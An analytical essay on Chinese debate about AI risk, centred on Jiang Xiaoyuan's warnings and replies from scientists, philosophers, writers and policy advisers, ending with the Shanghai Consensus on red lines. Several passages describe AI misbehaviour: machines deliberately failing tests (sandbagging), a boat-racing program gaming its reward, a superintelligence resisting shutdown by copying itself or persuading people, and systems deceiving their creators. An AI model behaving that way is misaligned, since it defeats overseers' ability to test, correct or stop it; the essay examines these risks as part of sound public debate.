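# Jiang Xiaoyuan's place in Chinese debate on AI ethics and risk

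## Who Jiang Xiaoyuan is and what he has said about AI

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who has warned Chinese audiences since at least 2015 that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. He approaches the subject from the humanities, through the history of science and science fiction, and believes people should prevent some dangerous technologies from being developed at all. His influence on the Chinese debate is hard to judge, and any assessment has to start with his arguments and scientists' replies to them.

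When he spoke about AI in 2015 and 2017, Jiang headed his university's institute for the history and culture of science. He also reviewed, studied and translated science fiction. In *善可有恶果，恶可有善因* ("Good can have evil results, evil can have good causes"), Jiang (2012) discussed a novel by Wang Jinkang (王晋康) in which God turns out to be an extraterrestrial. He compared the plot with the proposal that humans have never met aliens because more advanced civilisations keep the Earth as a sort of zoo and avoid disturbing it. He later used stories about AI in much the same way, as a source of hypotheses.

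Jiang and his colleague Mu Yunqiu (穆蕴秋) studied the science fiction that the journal *Nature* publishes alongside its research. During that work they came across an article by Eugene Garfield promoting the impact factor, a score based on how often researchers cite a journal's papers, which led them to investigate the measure. Jiang (2017) presented their findings in a public lecture, *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We can no longer kneel to the impact factor!"). He said that ten years earlier the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities would pay 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for a single paper in *Nature*. He attributed the journal's almost mythical standing in China to clever marketing from the 1990s onwards and to its impact factor, which ranked it ninth among 8,778 indexed journals in 2016.

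The lecture fits into a wider dispute over scientism, the belief that science can settle every important question and needs no limits set from outside it. Jiang is a critic of scientism, a word Chinese scholars were arguing over long before they argued over AI. Xiao Xianjing (2002), in *概论科学主义与反科学主义* ("On scientism and anti-scientism"), described one camp that wanted to promote scientism because Chinese science was still underdeveloped, and another that treated it as a term of abuse. A critic of scientism can accept that a project is excellent science and still ask who gave permission for it, which is the question Jiang asks about AI.

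### The remarks of 2015

In April 2015 the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* (文汇报) ran a long feature on whether AI would become humanity's "terminator". A science journal reprinted it that year in an issue on the World Robot Conference. The reporter, Liu Liyuan (2015), quoted Jiang at length in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?").

Jiang's timetable ran from the narrow AI of the day to strong AI, and then to superintelligence. In Chinese debate, strong AI is a machine with general abilities at or above the human level, and some writers assume that it would also be conscious. Superintelligence far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Jiang thought the first step might take decades. For the second, he cited forecasts of between two and thirty years and said everyone agreed that it would be fast. He concluded that a loss of control, in which people can no longer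 direct, correct or stop the machines, would become apparent with strong AI and total with superintelligence. He illustrated the acceleration with the film *Lucy*, whose heroine's mental powers grow uncontrollably once they pass a threshold. He offered no mechanism of his own for it, but Liu cited Stephen Hawking's fear that a machine of human ability would redesign itself faster and faster while humans were limited by slow biological evolution.

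Jiang and Mu had just finished translating an anthology of the *Nature* stories, and ten or so of them dealt with AI. Most ended badly or absurdly. Jiang explained that Western science fiction writers and front-line researchers seemed to have an unwritten understanding that fiction's job was to question the research and imagine the harm it might do. Liu took the stories as a sign that the fear of AI had some basis. But Jiang's own account of the genre makes them poor evidence of that, since writers who see it as their job to imagine harm will write unhappy endings whether or not the research is dangerous. Their stories can raise a possibility but can't show how likely it is. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin writes in *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation") that science fiction films breed needless hope and needless panic about AI.

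He had a stronger argument against the claim that machines could never overtake people. Its supporters argued that AI is a human product that imitates humans, and that an imitation cannot exceed its model. Jiang replied that no theorem forbids a created thing from surpassing its maker, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He accepted that AI was still a long way behind in 2015, but argued that nobody can foresee a technical breakthrough, so the size of the gap didn't show how long it would take to close. His argument refutes the claim that machines can never overtake people, but it doesn't establish whether they will do so soon.

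Li Jie (李杰), who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, gave Liu a better objection. He said that machines do learn, but only within a program that a human writes. Jiang described a board-game program he owned, which kept improving by studying strong players' games on the internet, until he won fewer than one game in five. Then he found a Ming dynasty opening that no online database contained, and his share of wins rose to 70%. A programmer could close the gap with a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who kept beating it. Jiang wondered whether a program could ever write such a rule for itself. He said that would be frightening, though he admitted there was hardly any evidence for it yet. He worried that people might not notice when it happened, and that by the time the signs were plain it could be too late.

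In 2015 Jiang also speculated that enough complexity might produce feelings, and he saw no unbridgeable gap between intelligence and emotion. In another speculative remark that year, he took from Isaac Asimov the idea that a robot's body size limits its intelligence, and argued that the internet removes this limit because a networked system could draw on thousands of computers. He said such a system would need no body, since it could order parts and have them assembled. He told Liu that AI and bioengineering were the two most dangerous things humanity was doing.

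Liu, the reporter, sorted the general worry about AI into three layers: misuse and technical faults, human dependence on machines, and machines that turn on people. Nearly all of Jiang's own remarks in the feature concern the third. His attention to less extreme effects AI might have on society appears only two years later.

### The round table of July 2017

On 8 July 2017, some weeks after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 at Go, *Wenhui Daily* hosted a discussion between Jiang and two scientists before an audience of just over 300. Wei Hui (危辉), a computer scientist at Fudan University, gave the main lecture. The other scientist, Lin Longnian (林龙年), studied the brain at East China Normal University. The sociologist Yu Hai (于海), also of Fudan, moderated and tended to side with Jiang. The edited transcript, *Wenhui Daily*'s *人工智能* (2017) ("Artificial intelligence"),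 matters because it shows specialists responding to Jiang directly. During the discussion, Jiang accepted that he was a technological pessimist, someone who expects the harms of some technologies to outgrow their benefits.

He began with work, saying that China led the world in the use of industrial robots and should think about the workers who would lose their jobs. He could accept robots that brought a real advance in how a factory makes its product, but he said local governments should not encourage robots that only lowered costs. He then questioned the standard reassurance that new technology creates new jobs as it destroys old ones. He said the same experts also predict that AI will be able to do more than 90% of all jobs, and he asked whether that 90% included the new ones.

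Nobody on the stage answered him. His question is a good one, but it is a problem only for someone who holds both beliefs and takes the forecast to mean that machines will have nearly every ability an employer pays for. If the 90% refers only to today's occupations, people could still work in new ones. Wei did not hold both beliefs. In his lecture, which *Wenhui Daily* (2017) printed a day after the round table, he cited Hawking's prediction that machines would take over half of 750 occupations within twenty years, and said that people who expect this underestimate how complex the jobs are.

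A personnel manager in the audience said her company's solar panel plant in Hangzhou had brought in mechanical arms and cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80. Wei answered that factories in Zhejiang struggled to find workers after every Spring Festival, so automation was the general trend, and the pains it caused were perhaps unavoidable in industrial change. His reply is fair for jobs nobody wants to fill, but it doesn't address a society in which most people have no job to go to. Jiang feared that outcome for political reasons. He said people without work might live in comfort or turn creative, but they would also have unlimited time to store up grievances, and no existing social order was ready for them. The argument holds together to this point, but on the stage he had gone further, from mass unemployment to irreversible instability and finally to AI destroying humanity, without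 explaining how the last step would happen.

Jiang did better in the exchange over the tiger cub. Wei had shown a slide on driverless cars whose accidents leave nobody clearly guilty, and Jiang asked what he proposed to do about such harms. Wei said that researchers still understood them poorly and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. Asked whether he saw a problem in that, Wei said he did and gave an example. A self-driving car can confuse a traffic light with other red and green objects, so an engineer might give every junction an internet address where the car can look up the state of the light. Someone could hack the site and change the signal, but a designer who has never tried the idea will still want to try it.

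Jiang thanked Wei for his vivid answer and drew a comparison with the Chinese idiom 养虎为患, which means to rear a tiger and so invite disaster. People who do this, he said, tell themselves that the cub is small and far from eating anyone, when it would be more reasonable to think about the danger before deciding whether to keep a tiger. Wei replied that while risks are small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether something is challenging and feasible. This is an honest description of engineers, but it fails as a defence because it is exactly the attitude Jiang was complaining about.

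The tiger comparison assumes that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and Wei's lecture gave good reasons to doubt this. He reviewed seventy years of missed forecasts, including programs that were to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, by 2000, the robot secretaries imagined in the 1960s, and Japan's failed "fifth generation" computer of the 1980s. He told the audience that a computer would break down if someone gave it, in ordinary words, the old schoolroom puzzle of working out how many chickens and rabbits are in a cage from the number of heads and legs. On that view, researchers were raising something closer to a house cat. Language models now solve such puzzles with ease, and Jiang's 2015 remark that the distance on a given day is a poor guide to the time left has aged better than Wei's examples. Wei was no optimist by temperament either,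 and his lecture also listed dangers, including unequal access to the technology, unemployment, lost privacy, and drones or vehicles out of control.

Lin put up more resistance. When Yu observed that human extinction would violate the highest principle, survival, Lin answered that extinction was not certain, since there was a 50% chance that we would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that they would wipe us out. The figure was surely offhand, but Jiang took it at face value and asked why anyone would then build them. He said the harmful edge of the double-edged sword was getting longer, so people had to stop certain technologies at the source. Lin replied that American and British scientists would carry on regardless, and that a country that stopped would either end up backward and beaten, like China a century before, or disappear. He drew a comparison with brain research in his own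 laboratory, where killing animals is evil by Jiang's reasoning, but the findings can save patients.

Lin also replied that science can always do both good and harm, and that the people who use it do the harm, not the scientists. This works for a tool that does nothing until someone uses it, but Jiang was talking about a machine that acts on its own. Lin had just given such machines an even chance of wiping out humanity, and in that case there would be no user to blame. Lin later tried to reassure a journalist in the audience by saying that humanity had survived its weapons of mass destruction so far, but this is weak reassurance because every existing species has survived so far.

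The quarrel over scientism behind this came into the open during the questions. Lin said that philosophy is speculation and science is practice, and that philosophy withdraws wherever science arrives. Jiang argued the reverse, citing Hawking. In *The Grand Design*, Hawking argued that people describe the world through successive pictures, none of them final, and Jiang inferred that scientists eventually hand unknown matters back to philosophers. The book is an awkward source for this argument, since Hawking and his co-author declare near its beginning that philosophy is dead. But Jiang's case for outside limits on AI doesn't depend on Hawking, because even when experiments can establish what a machine does, people still have to decide whether they want it.

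Wei suggested that countries might legislate on AI, as they had on cloning, and draw the line at consciousness. Researchers could imitate calculation, reasoning and memory, but would stop at awareness. Jiang replied that machines with bad intentions might secretly agree to fail the Turing test, even though they could pass it, to avoid alarming humans. He had already raised this idea with Liu in 2015.

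As a prediction, this assumes without showing it that a machine would have its own motives and the means to conspire. No failed test could count against it, because the machine might have failed on purpose. The point about testing is sound, though. Passing a test shows that a machine has an ability, but failing shows that it lacks the ability only if it was trying to pass. Safety researchers now take this problem seriously and call it sandbagging. Wei's law would need a test for consciousness, but Wei himself told the audience that science had not explained how consciousness arises and might never do so by its usual method of taking things apart. A legislator could hardly tell when a machine had become conscious. Lin then further weakened the case for the law by predicting that conscious robots would be a major direction of research and that every country would devote large resources to them.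 He had argued that no country could risk stopping, and that reasoning would also apply to stopping short of consciousness.

A woman from an aerospace company asked whether humans and machines might instead evolve together. Jiang thought merging would only be a gentle way of eliminating humans. He said that people know who they are by their memories, and that implanted memory was among the first things advocates of merging discussed. Anyone who could write to a person's memory could leave that person unable to say who they were.

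### Conceding the race

Jiang immediately conceded Lin's point that if China did not develop AI, foreign competitors would. He then cited Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt to pursue the atomic bomb for fear that Nazi Germany would build one first, and who late in life signed a declaration against the use of nuclear weapons. According to Jiang, Einstein had recognised that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had acted under compulsion. Jiang's book *今天让科学做什么* ("What should we have science do today?") divides science and technology into four types. On stage he described two of them, contested work that nobody needs to do and contested work that one now has no choice but to do, and put AI in the second. He said that Americans were keenest on AI's military uses, and that if China developed military AI it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the programme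 that gave the country its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite.

This position is formally compatible with wanting to stop dangerous technologies at the source. Jiang had said only that some technologies must be stopped, and he can hold that a world without military AI would be better while denying that China could bring it about by abstaining alone. His advice on factory robots suggests how the two views might be reconciled. Local governments face no military pressure to subsidise machines that merely save wages, so restraint there does little harm, whereas restraint in weapons could do a great deal. But Jiang did not make this distinction himself, and he placed AI as a whole among the things one has to do.

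The concession still weakens Jiang's position considerably. Stopping at the source would require the competitors to stop together, and he proposed no treaty, inspection or other way to achieve that. The Einstein story does not help him, because the declaration came after the bombs existed and concerned their use, and Jiang thinks such late regulation is inadequate. Lin's argument therefore leaves the moral claim standing but removes most of its practical content. On this view, AI is still dangerous, but China must develop it because its competitors are doing so, and the only remaining rule is that a country should do such work reluctantly and remember why it was reluctant.

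Jiang is the only person on the stage recorded as changing his mind, and only on this one point. Wei acknowledged a problem but gave no sign that he would work differently, and Lin remained as convinced of the race as before. The remarks of 2015 and 2017, which a newspaper edited for print from conversation, show Jiang's position before today's language models arrived. Only other people's words and decisions can show whether he changed what anyone outside the hall thought or did.

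## How other Chinese humanities scholars and writers judge the danger

Liu Yidong (刘益东), who studies catastrophic risks from science and technology, warned before Jiang did that AI could endanger humanity. In 1999 Liu introduced the term destructive knowledge (致毁知识) for knowledge that makes mass destruction possible and that nobody can unlearn. According to *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk") by Wang Yanyu (2020) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Liu applied the idea to AI, arguing that AI could threaten human safety before it surpassed human intelligence in all areas, and that it could produce destructive knowledge itself. For both claims Wang cites an article from 2002, thirteen years before Jiang's remarks in *Wenhui Daily*.

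Jiang expected people to lose control once strong AI arrived. The danger Liu describes doesn't require strong AI, only a program that finds a deadly compound and a person willing to use it. Wang mentions an AI method, shown at a US Department of Energy meeting in 2018, that had discovered nearly 6,000 unknown viruses. Much more is needed to turn a virus into a weapon, and the same method might help prevent an epidemic. But Liu denies that good uses can make up for catastrophic ones, and he calls this the dilemma of the double-edged sword. His argument answers Lin Longnian's reassurance at the 2017 round table better than Jiang did, because a cure developed in one laboratory doesn't undo the harm caused by a release from another.

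Liu also doubts that ethics can restrain research, because no code binds every expert. Wang supports this view with the example of autonomous weapons. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at United Nations talks in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons. Wang wants red lines for research, enforced by penalties. His example supports Liu's doubt more than Wang's own proposal, because the governments that would have to enforce the penalties include those that opposed formal negotiations.

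Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, treats that obstacle as a problem of world politics. In a 2018 article in the journal 哲学动态 ("Philosophical Trends"), he wrote that AI could bring an irreparable end to humanity, or at least to human history. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, compared him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for his work on superintelligence. According to Ding, Zhao lists four nearer-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. He sets three conditions for making it safe. Energy would have to be almost boundless, so that people and machines did not compete for it. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that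 destroys any system that tries to rewrite its own program. The world would also need a new politics, which Zhao calls "all under heaven" (天下).

The political condition addresses the gap in Jiang's position, which had no way to make competing countries stop together. But safety would then depend on a world order far more ambitious than any arms treaty, and superintelligence might well arrive before that order does. A system that learns is always changing, so the bomb would have to distinguish forbidden changes from ordinary learning, and a superintelligence might find a way round it. Zhao sounds unsure too. In an endorsement for a book on superintelligence, which Fudan University has put online, he wrote that all response strategies "may prove ineffective" and hoped that time would wait for humanity.

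### Whether a dangerous machine needs a mind

Much of the disagreement with Jiang and Zhao is about consciousness. Yu Hai, Jiang's ally at the 2017 round table, disagreed with him on this. When an engineer asked Yu about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would end organic humanity, he replied in *Wenhui Daily* (2017) that Harari was right to describe machines as intelligent but not conscious, but that the prediction then failed because it assumed conscious machines. Yu couldn't say whether anyone could ever give a machine a mind. He trusted future humans not to let their own creation destroy them, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's forecast of a race to build conscious robots.

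Yuan Wei (2021), a Marxist scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, makes the fuller case in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is AI to rule or serve human beings?"). He quotes Zhao's sentence about the end of humanity and objects that such fears treat AI as a kind of person. He argues that people are set apart by practice (实践), the purposeful activity by which they change the world. He borrows Marx's point that even the worst architect, unlike a bee, has the building in mind before starting work. A machine has no such plan. It only carries out instructions or an algorithm, and it can't create because it can't go beyond what the algorithm allows. Nor does it know what it is doing. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. A machine lacks even an animal's need for food. Yuan concludes that AI is "machine 2.0" and can't rule anybody.

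Even if all of this were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a machine could do irreversible harm without the purpose that ruling may require. Wang Yanyu had already distinguished two meanings of strong AI. He dismissed the first, a machine that becomes conscious and decides to control people, as more philosophy than science. He took seriously the second, a machine that forms or changes its own goals, and did not require it to be conscious. He also describes present-day cases of AI slipping out of control, including a program that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game. It scored more by going in circles, and kept doing so even as it caught fire and hit other boats. The program did not invent a goal, since it was pursuing the points its designers had offered, but it shows that a machine without a mind can depart from what its makers wanted.

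Yuan's premises have also become outdated. He wrote that a learning program can do nothing outside its particular setting until somebody adds a new algorithm, but today's language models move between very different tasks without one. At a round table in March 2026, published as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The gravity of reality and the boundary of imagination"; Mi Lei, Liu Cixin, Zhou Hongyi and colleagues 2026), Zhou, the founder of the software company 360, described AI agents built with a program called OpenClaw. Yuan had ruled out machines that devise their own means, but these agents look online for tools to carry out an instruction and write one if they find none.

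The agent Zhou describes still takes its instruction from a person, and nothing in the description suggests that it is aware of itself. So Yuan can keep his claim about self-awareness and perhaps the one about ultimate purposes, but neither supports his assurance that AI will stay within limits that people set.

The other half of Yuan's argument is about ownership and doesn't depend on what machines can do. Under capitalism, he says, AI puts workers out of their jobs, widens inequality and lets a rich minority re-engineer themselves, and in war it might even lead humanity to destroy itself. Under socialism, he says, the same machines give people free time, and the remaining risks are controllable. Yuan is clearer than Jiang about who gains when machines replace workers. But he deduces his claims about socialism from Marx and offers no Chinese case, although the 2017 round table had produced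 one, the Hangzhou solar plant that replaced workers with mechanical arms. His argument needs facts such as whether those workers gained free time or only lost their wages. Public ownership also wouldn't stop a system from misreading an instruction.

### Science fiction as a guide to AI

Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾) criticises films about AI, the source of many of Jiang's ideas. In 2022 he explained why these films get AI wrong even when their makers mean well. A drama needs characters the audience can feel for, and science fiction should also explain some science. Viewers who can follow gene editing will not sit through five minutes on neural networks, so film-makers leave out the technology and show a robot with a personality. Xu thinks audiences learn from this that AI looks human, sees everything from a god's viewpoint, and easily talks and sympathises with people.

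Jiang avoided the first mistake, since he argued in 2015 that a networked system would need no body. Xu has turned out to be wrong about conversation. Three months before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that existing technology could hardly produce a program that talked as freely as the one in the film *Her*, and that chat programs could only handle topics within a set range. Language models now talk fluently about almost anything, though whether they feel anything is a separate question.

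Xu's case against the god's viewpoint is more interesting. In the film *I, Robot*, a central computer calculates that it must kill some people so that the rest can flourish. Xu replies that computing power isn't knowledge. The computer's calculation treats people only as consumers of a fixed stock of resources. It leaves out that they also produce things, that ageing populations shrink, and that people belong to nations and families with conflicting interests. But a computer that reasons badly is still dangerous if it controls weapons. Xu adds that he can hardly imagine any organisation wanting a weapon wholly outside human control, though people seldom lose control of a machine on purpose. He is more persuasive when he says that a real system would have to take sides between human groups, and so would set people against each other instead of uniting machines against humanity. Jiang overlooks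 that possibility in nearly all his 2015 remarks.

How far Xu's criticism applies to Jiang depends on how Jiang uses a story. When he used *Lucy* to illustrate runaway intelligence, the film added nothing to the forecast. The criticism applies fully when he reasoned from Asimov's idea about robot bodies to the danger of the internet, because he treated a writer's premise as a fact about machines. But his suggestion that a machine might fail a test on purpose raises a real difficulty for testing, and anyone can examine it without having read a story. Fiction therefore gives Jiang possibilities rather than evidence, and he has to argue for each one on other grounds. Xu chose to write about film and television because they reach more people than books. The short stories from *Nature* that Jiang translated didn't need parts for actors, so there was less reason to make their machines look human.

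Liu Cixin (刘慈欣), the author of *The Three-Body Problem* and China's best-known science fiction writer, doubts that fiction is much good even at raising possibilities. At the March 2026 round table, he said that science fiction is less imaginative than science, and that scientists were playing with the genre's most admired ideas a century ago. When he wrote *The Wandering Earth*, he thought humanity could survive either by fleeing in spaceships or by moving the planet. Today, he said, he would add a more obvious option, uploading everybody to a computer.

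Neither objection shows the danger is imaginary. The Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) agrees that novels and films show humans and machines in violent conflict because conflict makes a better plot. But Yang (2026) warns in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas") that scholars who focus on superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment mislead the discussion.

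### Giving control away

Liu Cixin mainly fears that people will gradually hand control to AI, not that robots will rebel. He expects people to hand over repetitive work first, then more important decisions, and eventually much of the running of society, which he called a road of no return. The AI might give the power back on request, but by then people might not want it or know how to use it. Liu adds a step missing from Jiang's argument by describing how people could lose control without a hostile machine, though his scenario stops short of extinction.

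Zhou had seen a small version of this in his own programming. His agents wrote more code than he had time to read, and he could not keep up with managing them. Extrapolating from his own experience, he expects programmers to hand over checking and maintenance too, until they can no longer write code themselves and AI controls the software that people depend on.

Liu did not propose to stop any of it. He saw no good choice except to adapt, perhaps by giving up the old rule that those who don't work shall not eat. The moderator, the technology investor Mi Lei, suggested more hopefully that humans and machines could merge into descendants who carry on human civilisation. Liu thought people might be consoling themselves with this idea. If AI overtakes humans like an express train and keeps accelerating, he said, adding a small human part to it will make little difference. Jiang had rejected merging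 for another reason, the loss of personal identity.

Han Shuifa (韩水法), a philosopher at Peking University, welcomes the change that Jiang feared. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), Han (2019) accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or exterminate people. But he still wants humans to take a conscious part in their own evolution, and argues that they improve their own intellect as they improve their machines. That gives some reason for confidence only as long as people keep pace with the machines, and Liu's train illustrates what happens if they don't.

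Yang's position is harder to classify. *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (Yang 2025) compares the development of AI to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. Yang finds three breaks in the path from narrow AI through general intelligence to superintelligence, which is usually seen as continuous, as in Jiang's 2015 timetable. First a tool becomes an agent, then the agent becomes something that knows things in its own right, and finally its existence puts human existence in question. Zhao had called the arrival of AI an "upgrade of existence", meaning an invention that opens up a new way of life and defines a new possible world. Yang prefers "leap" for superintelligence because he thinks "upgrade" suggests too smooth a change.

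Yang uses switching off as a test. People can switch off a broken appliance without explaining why, but a superintelligence might respond to the threat by copying itself or talking people out of it. Yang hopes for a contract between humans and machines, and for machines that hold humanity as their highest purpose and would shut themselves down when asked. He argues that humans and machines are not by nature harmful to each other and develop better together. He also suggests that people may have no option but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. This is hard to reconcile with his own warning that it might wipe out life and reset civilisation. If people can only trust such a machine blindly once it exists, that is a strong reason to ask Jiang's question about the tiger cub before anyone builds one.

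### What people should allow

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026), philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, argue in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* that people fear machine rule because they don't understand how AI works and turn it into a god. They argue that AI imitates some functions of the brain's left half and can never replace the intuition and imagination they assign to the right. Xu's description of AlphaGo counts against this argument, because he explains that deep learning gave the program something like a player's feel for the whole board, which is the kind of ability Wang and Zhang reserve for humans.

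Wang and Zhang nevertheless reach a practical conclusion close to Jiang's. They hold that people ought not to do everything that technology makes possible, and they test this on Cook Ding, the butcher in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* whose skill amounts to an art. They object that an intelligent knife that could see every joint and cut better than he does would be expensive to build and repair, and that farmers would have to send their cattle to a central slaughterhouse. These objections would weaken as the knife became cheaper. Their better objection is that the work is good for the man who does it. They make the same point about a farmer who only presses a button, and about a child whose brush writes beautiful characters by itself. In these cases, the machine does harm even though it works perfectly and stays under control. Jiang hardly considered this kind of harm, since he worried about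 what idle people might do rather than what they would lose by not doing the work.

Wang and Zhang want engineers and ethicists to assess lines of research in advance and halt some of them. They don't name any that should be halted, or say what China should do if another country continued it.

Jiang, Zhao and Liu Yidong judge the danger most severe, and Han and Yang accept that the same worst case is possible. Jiang's position on what to do about it is less clear. His principle of stopping dangerous technologies at the source goes further than Zhao's plan to limit superintelligence through engineering and politics, but his concession about the race with other countries leaves him, in practice, close to Liu Cixin, who would adapt. Writers who see more danger don't always propose stricter measures. Wang and Zhang think machine rule is a myth but would halt some research, while Yang thinks extinction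 is possible but recommends trust.

Jiang was not the first to give the general warning. Liu Yidong had published a version of it long before, and Wang Yanyu quotes one that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. Jiang reaches it through a critique of scientism and through science fiction, and none of these other authors argues in quite that way. The similarities between them don't establish who influenced whom, because Chinese writers on the subject could read the same foreign warnings, especially Hawking's. In 2021, Yuan quoted Zhao as his Chinese example of the fear of extinction.

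## How Chinese scientists and policy advisers speak about the same risks

China's leaders have called in scientists to brief them on AI. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision, lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. DigiChina published a translation of the lecture, Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials. Three months later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that a system that directs its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. He had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

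Other advisers have had a permanent platform since February 2025, when a group of institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names three influential people in it: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao and Xue can make their case to ministers, whereas Jiang made his to newspaper readers and a hall of about 300 people. The two also share more of his fears than Wei Hui or Lin Longnian did in 2017.

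### What they fear

Yao (姚期智) is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports an interview at the 2025 conference in which he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the strong AI of Jiang's timetable, was arriving faster than expected. He worried that AGI lacks the theoretical guarantees that traditional algorithm design offers. Without them, nobody can rule out in advance that a machine is dangerous, even if it turns out to be safe. A month earlier he had warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and had called for attention to existential risks. MIRI, an American research institute, includes both remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that selects statements showing China's willingness to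 cooperate.

Zeng Yi (曾毅), who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is blunter. MIRI quotes his 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, in which he said that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he doubts that adjusting a model according to people's feedback, the usual way to give it human values, will work on a superintelligence. He would like such a machine to develop its own empathy and altruism, but he fears that it could turn out "super-malevolent" and advises slowing down. He doesn't explain how anyone would know which way it was developing.

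Xue Lan (薛澜), who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, spoke to *People's Daily* in July 2026, and Pekingnology (2026) translated the interview. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. Asked why other countries were more anxious than China, he said that Europe and the United States went through the earlier industrial revolutions first and remembered the painful adjustment, whereas the technologies were mature by the time they reached China. He accepted that China also remembers falling behind, the memory Lin had appealed to against Jiang. Xue argued that China, now among the leaders, has a responsibility to explore the way forward for others.

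Xue gave no evidence for this explanation, and it fits only some of the anxiety. A memory of industrial upheaval might well make people fear for their jobs, but the Western worries he listed were fake content and technology out of control. He also said that people must never hand value judgements to AI, and that society can't let the companies building large models push it along without giving it a say in the direction. Both remarks come close to Jiang's case against scientism.

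Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute. On 13 June 2026 he answered 24 questions from reporters, and the exchange appears in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-minute in-depth conversation with Huang Tiejun"). According to the outlet's summary, he called AI's self-evolution, in which systems improve themselves, "feasible but uncontrollable" (可行但不可控), but opposed dramatising the danger. He thought people and machines might coexist rationally, because AI needs electricity and humans need food. But people also need electricity, so they would compete with AI for it, which Zhao Tingyang wanted to rule out.

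Huang was more reassuring about robots. He said developers would never let them act outside a framework of rules, and engineers could intervene at every computation because a robot's perceptions and intentions were completely transparent. But an engineer can record every number inside a neural network without knowing what the network will do next, and Huang's claim is hard to reconcile with a paper he co-wrote five years earlier. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence"), by Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues (2021), traced the risks of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.

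### The Shanghai Consensus

From 22 to 25 July 2025, Chinese and foreign experts met in Shanghai for the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss deception by AI. They agreed on a statement, the Shanghai Consensus, which says that some systems already show both the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI notes that participants in the earlier dialogues had treated such risks largely as future ones.

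According to IDAIS, as the organisers abbreviate the series, the statement contains three demands. Developers of advanced models should have to give assurance that these models are safe, through rigorous evaluations, attacks by testers looking for weaknesses, and monitoring before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines, meaning actions an AI must never take, and set up an international body to coordinate standards and check compliance. Researchers should look for ways to make systems safe from the start instead of adding protections later.

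More than thirty people signed the Shanghai statement, including Yao, Xue, Fu Ying, and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the technology company Baidu. The foreign signatories include the Turing laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. A co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun also signed, as did two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises on policy and writes standards. Huang and Zeng did not sign, but both had signed the statement from the Beijing dialogue in March 2024. Jiang signed none of the four statements issued between 2023 and 2025.

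The signatories also presented the statement to company executives and senior government officials. Before the conference, Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo.

### Red lines and refusal to develop

Some red lines amount to Jiang's demand to stop dangerous technologies at the source, though they sound milder. The Beijing statement called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Shanghai red lines forbid only the actions, so a company could build a system capable of them as long as the system never performed them. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If some systems can already deceive their creators, as the evidence discussed in Shanghai suggests, developers have crossed one of the Beijing lines,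 and it is unclear whether the signatories want those systems withdrawn.

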